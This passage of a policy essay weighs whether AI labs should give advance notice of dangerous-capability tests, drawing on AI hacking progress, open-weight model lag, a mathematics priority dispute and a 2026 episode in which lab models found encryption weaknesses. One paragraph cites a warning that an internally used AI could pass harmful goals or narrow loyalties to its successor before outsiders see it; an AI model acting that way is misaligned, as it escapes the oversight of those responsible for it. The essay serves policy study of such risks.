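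OpenAI can hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, because three weeks is too short to train, test and release a frontier model. According to AISI, hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. Its tracking is consistent with this. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later came out well above that trend. If general improvements to models produce dangerous abilities, a rival that hears about a planned hacking test learns little that it could not have worked out from its own models.

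In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well, provided the user gave it more help organising the work. This help is a form of elicitation. If it can make an ordinary model as good as a restricted one, a lab running a hacking study most needs to keep its elicitation method secret.

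Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a few weeks in which no comparable model was on general sale, plus the time the early partners had before the announcement. That was enough time for Mozilla, which could fix its own code, but not for most of the volunteers. By October, Anthropic was offering its strongest models, with fewer safeguards, to security professionals who passed its checks.

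### How long a lead lasts

There are few other frontier labs, and they have their own safeguards. A criminal would prefer an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its refusals. The time open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models roughly measures how long a dangerous ability stays out of general reach.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index in October, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag at four to seven months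 for two recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that governments could no longer keep strong hacking tools from criminals because open models had closed the gap. The measurements suggest this claim was several months premature. Six or seven months before Epoch AI's October finding was March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the head start over people who rely on open models may have lasted half a year.

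These figures put a rough upper limit on the harm that news of an experiment could do. If a lab gave notice six weeks before a study and the notice leaked on the first day, prompting the developer of an open model to start work six weeks earlier, a 93-day lag would shrink to 51 days, and a lag of six and a half months in cybersecurity to about five. In practice the loss would be much smaller, because developers of open models already work as fast as they can, without waiting for a rival's test. But this calculation covers only an earlier start, and a leaked method might save more than six weeks.

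A specific detail can help an attacker a great deal. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who knows only that Firefox has flaws must search millions of lines of code, but a fix shows where to look. For the same reason, Anthropic published only hashes for many of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, and promised the details once the flaws were fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI took similar care in December, withholding the methods behind their cryptographic findings.

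### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Mathematicians are arguing over a case in which a rival may have gained from hearing about unfinished work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

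The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and had not yet published. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

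Outsiders can't settle this dispute without both sides' records. If Buckmaster is right, hearing that a rival had a promising approach was enough to make OpenAI pursue the same one, and its agents finished in less than four days. That would be an alarming precedent for advance notice, because a rival might be able to repeat an experiment in less time than the notice period. If OpenAI is right, the two groups came to the problem independently, and secrecy would not have protected Buckmaster's lead.

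On either account, the dispute concerns the method. Mathematicians already knew the problem, and OpenAI would have known from the prize alone that people were trying to solve it. The race was also unusually similar to the one Armstrong and colleagues imagined, because most of the credit goes to whoever finishes first. There is no comparable prize for the first lab to measure how well a model hacks. Even in mathematics, work continued after the race was lost. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up with no outside force.

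The argument over Buckmaster's prompts does suggest that the rules for reviewers should cover the software they use. A reviewer who pastes a confidential test plan into a rival lab's chatbot may disclose far more than any notice would.

### When secrecy makes the race worse

Keeping quiet has dangers too, because people who know little about a rival may overestimate it, as the Americans did with Soviet missiles. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A lab that hears only rumours about another's secret model may likewise overestimate it and hurry. Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement to slow down, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

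Disclosure calms a race if it corrects an exaggerated fear, but it is hard to know beforehand whether it will. A lab that learned its rivals' true capabilities in 2026 would often have found them close behind, and in models of AI races, openness about capability does the most harm when rivals are close.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, objects to secrecy for a different reason, warning against a wide gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can see. A company may use one AI to help build its successor, which may inherit harmful goals or loyalty to only a few people. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be too late to intervene. Meanwhile, the public and most officials have no reason to react because they see only older models. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the company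 also slows development and internal use, and tentatively says Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The essay concedes that release lets rivals use a model for their own research or train on its outputs, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. It also accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. That concession is worth taking seriously because, in late May, most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known fix.

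Advance notice could narrow the gap in knowledge between labs and outsiders without giving rivals anything to train on. If a lab had to announce that it was about to test an internal model for Critical hacking ability, officials and perhaps the public would know months earlier that such a model might exist. This would probably be inadequate by the reasoning in AI Futures Notes, which argues that even access for selected partners misses most of the benefit, because people understand what a model can do only when they can use it. A paragraph about containment would certainly teach people less than using the model, but it would still tell them more than they now know about most experiments.

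### How little release evidence proves about notice

Almost all of this evidence comes from releases and announcements, which differ from an advance notice in ways that bias the evidence in both directions. A release proves that something works and lets customers study it, so it should help rivals far more than a statement of intent. The history of GPT-2 and GPT-4 therefore overstates the risk of giving notice.

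A notice, however, comes before a model is released. As METR argued, a model can be dangerous long before anyone releases it, and a thief who learns when a training run will end knows when to try to steal the weights. No measurement of how quickly rivals copy a finished product captures that risk. The lag of open models is also counted from a closed model's release, which is too late for this purpose. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it.

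The most direct evidence is one case, the outside review of the gpt-oss experiment. METR and other reviewers saw far more than a notice about containment would need to include, and nobody appears to have reported a leak. However, there were few reviewers, OpenAI published the method soon afterwards, and a leak to a competent spy would leave no public trace.

Labs could collect better evidence by sending each recipient a slightly different version of the notice, an old counter-intelligence technique. Each version would change some harmless detail, such as the name of the test network. If one of those names later turned up in a rival's documents or on a criminal forum, the lab would know whose copy had leaked.

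## The 2026 cryptography findings as a test of notice

In 2026, AI labs told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in encryption, and nobody told the public for months. This is the closest test so far of confidential notice, except that the labs reported only after running the experiments.

### What a mathematical weakness is

Encryption protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Much of it depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to undo. RSA, one of the two methods behind most secure web traffic, relies on multiplying two huge prime numbers. A computer can do this in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. The other method, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different calculation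 of the same sort. A mathematical weakness in such a method is a shortcut for undoing its calculation.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength should take about 2^128 steps, or 10^19 years at a trillion steps a second. If a shortcut halves the strength to 64 bits, breaking the key at that speed takes about seven months. But cryptographers also call a method "broken" if an attack takes fewer steps than the method was designed to require. An attack that takes 2^120 steps would break a 128-bit method in this sense, even though it would still take 4 × 10^16 years.

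A programmer can fix a software bug by correcting the program, but a mathematical weakness affects every program that uses the method, even those without bugs, so everyone has to move to a different method. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists some of the work the NSA recommends, such as making an inventory of where an organisation uses encryption and deciding what to do about equipment that can't be updated. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

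Waiting to switch encryption is risky even before an attack is practical, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital needs three years to switch and its records must stay private for ten years after that. An attack that becomes practical within the next 13 years would expose some of those records.

### From HAWK to the joint statement

Anthropic announced the first finding on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according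 to PostQuantum.com (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication put no users at risk.

The later findings concerned cryptography already in use, and the labs handled them very differently:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who outside the labs knew |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | Labs and the Trump administration discussed the labs' progress on the mathematics behind encryption | Officials |
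| October and November | Labs paused cryptography research at the NSA's request | Officials |
| 30 November | Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards | Selected cryptographers and the government first, then everyone |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in use | Everyone, but without the names of the methods |
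| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the weaknesses separately | Everyone, but still without the names |

Reports differ on who paused. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about their progress, but that it was unclear whether all of them had stopped work. A Reuters report from the same day, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that all three had. According to the report, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November. On 30 November, The Information had reported that OpenAI had paused. None of the three has confirmed that it paused, but the Reuters account is detailed and fits the earlier reports.

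In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, the two companies say they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them "promptly". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they reported the weaknesses.

The labs gave no known notice before the first experiments, but their reports came before the next ones. According to VandeHei, the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked them to stop at that point. Its request therefore worked much like prior review of a larger and more dangerous experiment, though nobody had set up such a review and the request apparently had no legal force.

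### What notice beforehand could have changed

If a lab had told the NSA in early summer that it was about to test an unreleased model on widely used encryption, the main benefit would have been better security for the results. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The NSA also asked them to confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A lab could have taken all these steps before the first test, when there were no findings to steal.

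Officials could also have agreed in advance how long a secret should last, which allies to tell and who would explain it to the public. They seem to have had little time for this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement a day after the NSA's warning and said a faster timetable for retiring the old methods was still to come.

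However, the labs' progress was faster than expected, so a lab giving honest notice might have told the NSA that the model would probably find nothing important. The NSA could have ignored the notice. It could also have refused permission, if it had the power, and then defenders would have had no new warning in December.

As a code-breaking agency, the NSA would also have a reason to stop a test that might expose one of its own methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. Soghoian offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say.

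System owners and the public would have gained much less from early notice. Before the tests, nobody knew which method would turn out to be weak, and the general advice would have been to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which the government was already recommending. President Trump had signed an order on 22 June to speed up the switch, and two days later *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) told federal agencies how to carry it out.

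A public notice would not have revealed much to rivals either. After the HAWK announcement, anyone could see that labs were using their best models to attack cryptography.

Outside cryptographers might have made the most difference. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that before publishing its lattice papers, Anthropic showed the results to the government and a panel of outside specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The same specialists could have advised before the experiments on which methods to test first, instead of only reviewing the findings afterward. There is a good case for starting with the new standards, because a flaw in them is easiest to fix before everyone has switched to them.

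### The case that confidential notice worked

Supporters of confidential notice can point to several successes. The secret lasted for months, and the methods remain private. The government warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, and VandeHei reports that all three were pleased with the specific guidance that followed. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

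The finding also has some confirmation from outside the labs and the American government, which both had reasons to present the episode favourably. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

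Full publication could have been dangerous because a working method would have helped criminals and foreign intelligence services immediately, while many banks and hospitals would have needed years to respond. On this evidence, the labs were right to withhold their methods.

### What the public was left to guess

The case for withholding the names of the affected methods is weaker. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in their joint warning only that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use". They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A security manager could not tell from this which systems to replace first.

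Specialists started to guess. The NSA's guidance told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that someone may have found a way for ordinary computers to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

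Others gave conflicting signals. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had received a briefing, and that he told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories. Faisal reports that the labs had not broken RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

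These guesses don't establish which method is weak. The NSA never said the methods on its list were broken, and had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway. But by then, skilled attackers could follow Valsorda's reasoning as easily as defenders could. Withholding the names mainly left less expert people without advice, including many who run the systems in question.

The lattice papers made the confusion worse. Anthropic had published them two days before the warning and said they made it somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. People therefore heard about a possible problem with the new methods just as the government was telling them to adopt those methods quickly. Otto's report on the day of the warning linked it to the papers. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say until 5 December that the private findings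 were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They could have said this on 2 December without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can knock important systems offline. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have promised to stay silent and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. If so, they cannot correct false rumours, even though they are best placed to do it.

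Other countries had little say. People everywhere use the same encryption, but it is unclear whether any foreign government except Britain's received a briefing. The United States has an official process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws its agencies know about, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the labs and the agencies would decide when to disclose such attacks, and nobody would represent foreign users or the owners of affected systems.

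### What bitcoin's fall does and does not prove

Bitcoin's price fell by more than 20% that week, and the price of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, fell by 15%, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Investors had reason to worry because bitcoin owners prove their ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, and an attacker who could forge one could spend someone else's money. However, bitcoin uses a different 256-bit curve from P-256, so the attack may not work on bitcoin even if the rumour about P-256 is true.

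It is hard to say how much of the fall the disclosure caused. Reuters attributes the fall to the warning on Wednesday 2 December, while Wheatley attributes it to a disclosure on Friday. A careful estimate would track prices minute by minute around each announcement and compare them with the prices of assets that do not depend on encryption. Even a clear link would show only what traders feared. Nobody appears to have reported a theft that used the new weaknesses.

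The fall in bitcoin's price also does not show that secrecy was the problem. If the labs had named the weak method, the price might have fallen further or recovered within hours, depending on whether bitcoin relies on that method. Nobody can tell which is more likely without knowing the method.

The price drop does show one danger of confidential notice. Anyone who knew about the findings in October could have sold bitcoin before the public found out. There is no sign that anyone did, but a government that receives such notices should ban everyone who reads them from trading on the information.

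### Whether to slow the research

American officials fear that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause, because China cannot steal results that do not yet exist and because, as VandeHei notes, the labs police their own security. Sam Altman said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

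Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues against slowing down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she calls for careful disclosure but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If American researchers stop, she argues, others may find the same weaknesses and tell no one. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument in their joint statement and add that encryption becomes trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break it.

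A pause could help if it delays a theft until defenders have replaced the old methods, though Goldwasser is right that it does nothing to prevent independent discovery. The value of more research depends on what the labs attack. Finding another shortcut against elliptic curves would mostly give people one more reason to switch, which they have already been advised to do. Finding an attack on a post-quantum standard could keep the world from switching to something unsafe. So if the government wants to limit research, it should restrict attacks on the old methods first and let tests of the new ones continue under good security.

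The reported pause does not seem to be that selective. One of Reuters' sources said that leading American labs were at a virtual standstill just when attention was on weaknesses in older methods. A source also said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The pause deprives defenders of what they would have learned, but it does not mean that two thirds of the lead has gone, since the labs can keep improving their models while they leave cryptography alone.

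The NSA is now considering lasting rules. According to Geo News, they could include:

- government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work;
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result;
- limits on the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The first look would come after a result, so it would not require labs to give notice before an experiment. Clearances would apply earlier, but they control who does the work and don't address whether a particular test is wise. They would also exclude many of the labs' foreign staff. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

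The United States tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed. Soghoian expects this effort to fail too, because foreign companies would continue the work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. This is a strong objection to permanent restrictions. It is weaker against a pause of a few weeks with a fixed end, but no end date for the current pause has become public.

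### How long silence can protect anyone

Two labs separately found weaknesses, apparently within months of each other. This suggests that the ability comes from general progress in AI mathematics, as the American agencies also imply, and that a third group with a similar model could do the same. Google had also made some progress.

But two discoveries are too few for a reliable estimate of how long a secret will last. Suppose the labs made their discoveries two months apart, and that the chance of a second discovery stays constant over time, so the wait follows an exponential distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the average wait would then run from about two weeks to six and a half years. The labs have not released the dates, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures. The labs have also not said whether they found the same weakness.

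The more competitors there are, the sooner one of them is likely to find a given weakness. If one rival has a 10% chance each month of finding it, the weakness has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of staying undiscovered for six months. With five such rivals working independently, that chance falls to 4% (0.9^30). American and Chinese labs read the same mathematics papers and build similar models, so they may well make the same discoveries at about the same time.

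As another rough guide, if open-weight models lag in code-breaking by the six to seven months that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity, and Anthropic had its result by October, people using open models might reach a similar result around April or May 2027. They would probably need longer, because the labs used unreleased models, which are ahead of the ones Epoch AI compared. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption by mid-2027. But federal agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to complete the switch, according to Matishak and Martin. Silence may therefore last long enough to protect the two labs that made the discovery, but probably not most of the other people who depend on the same encryption.
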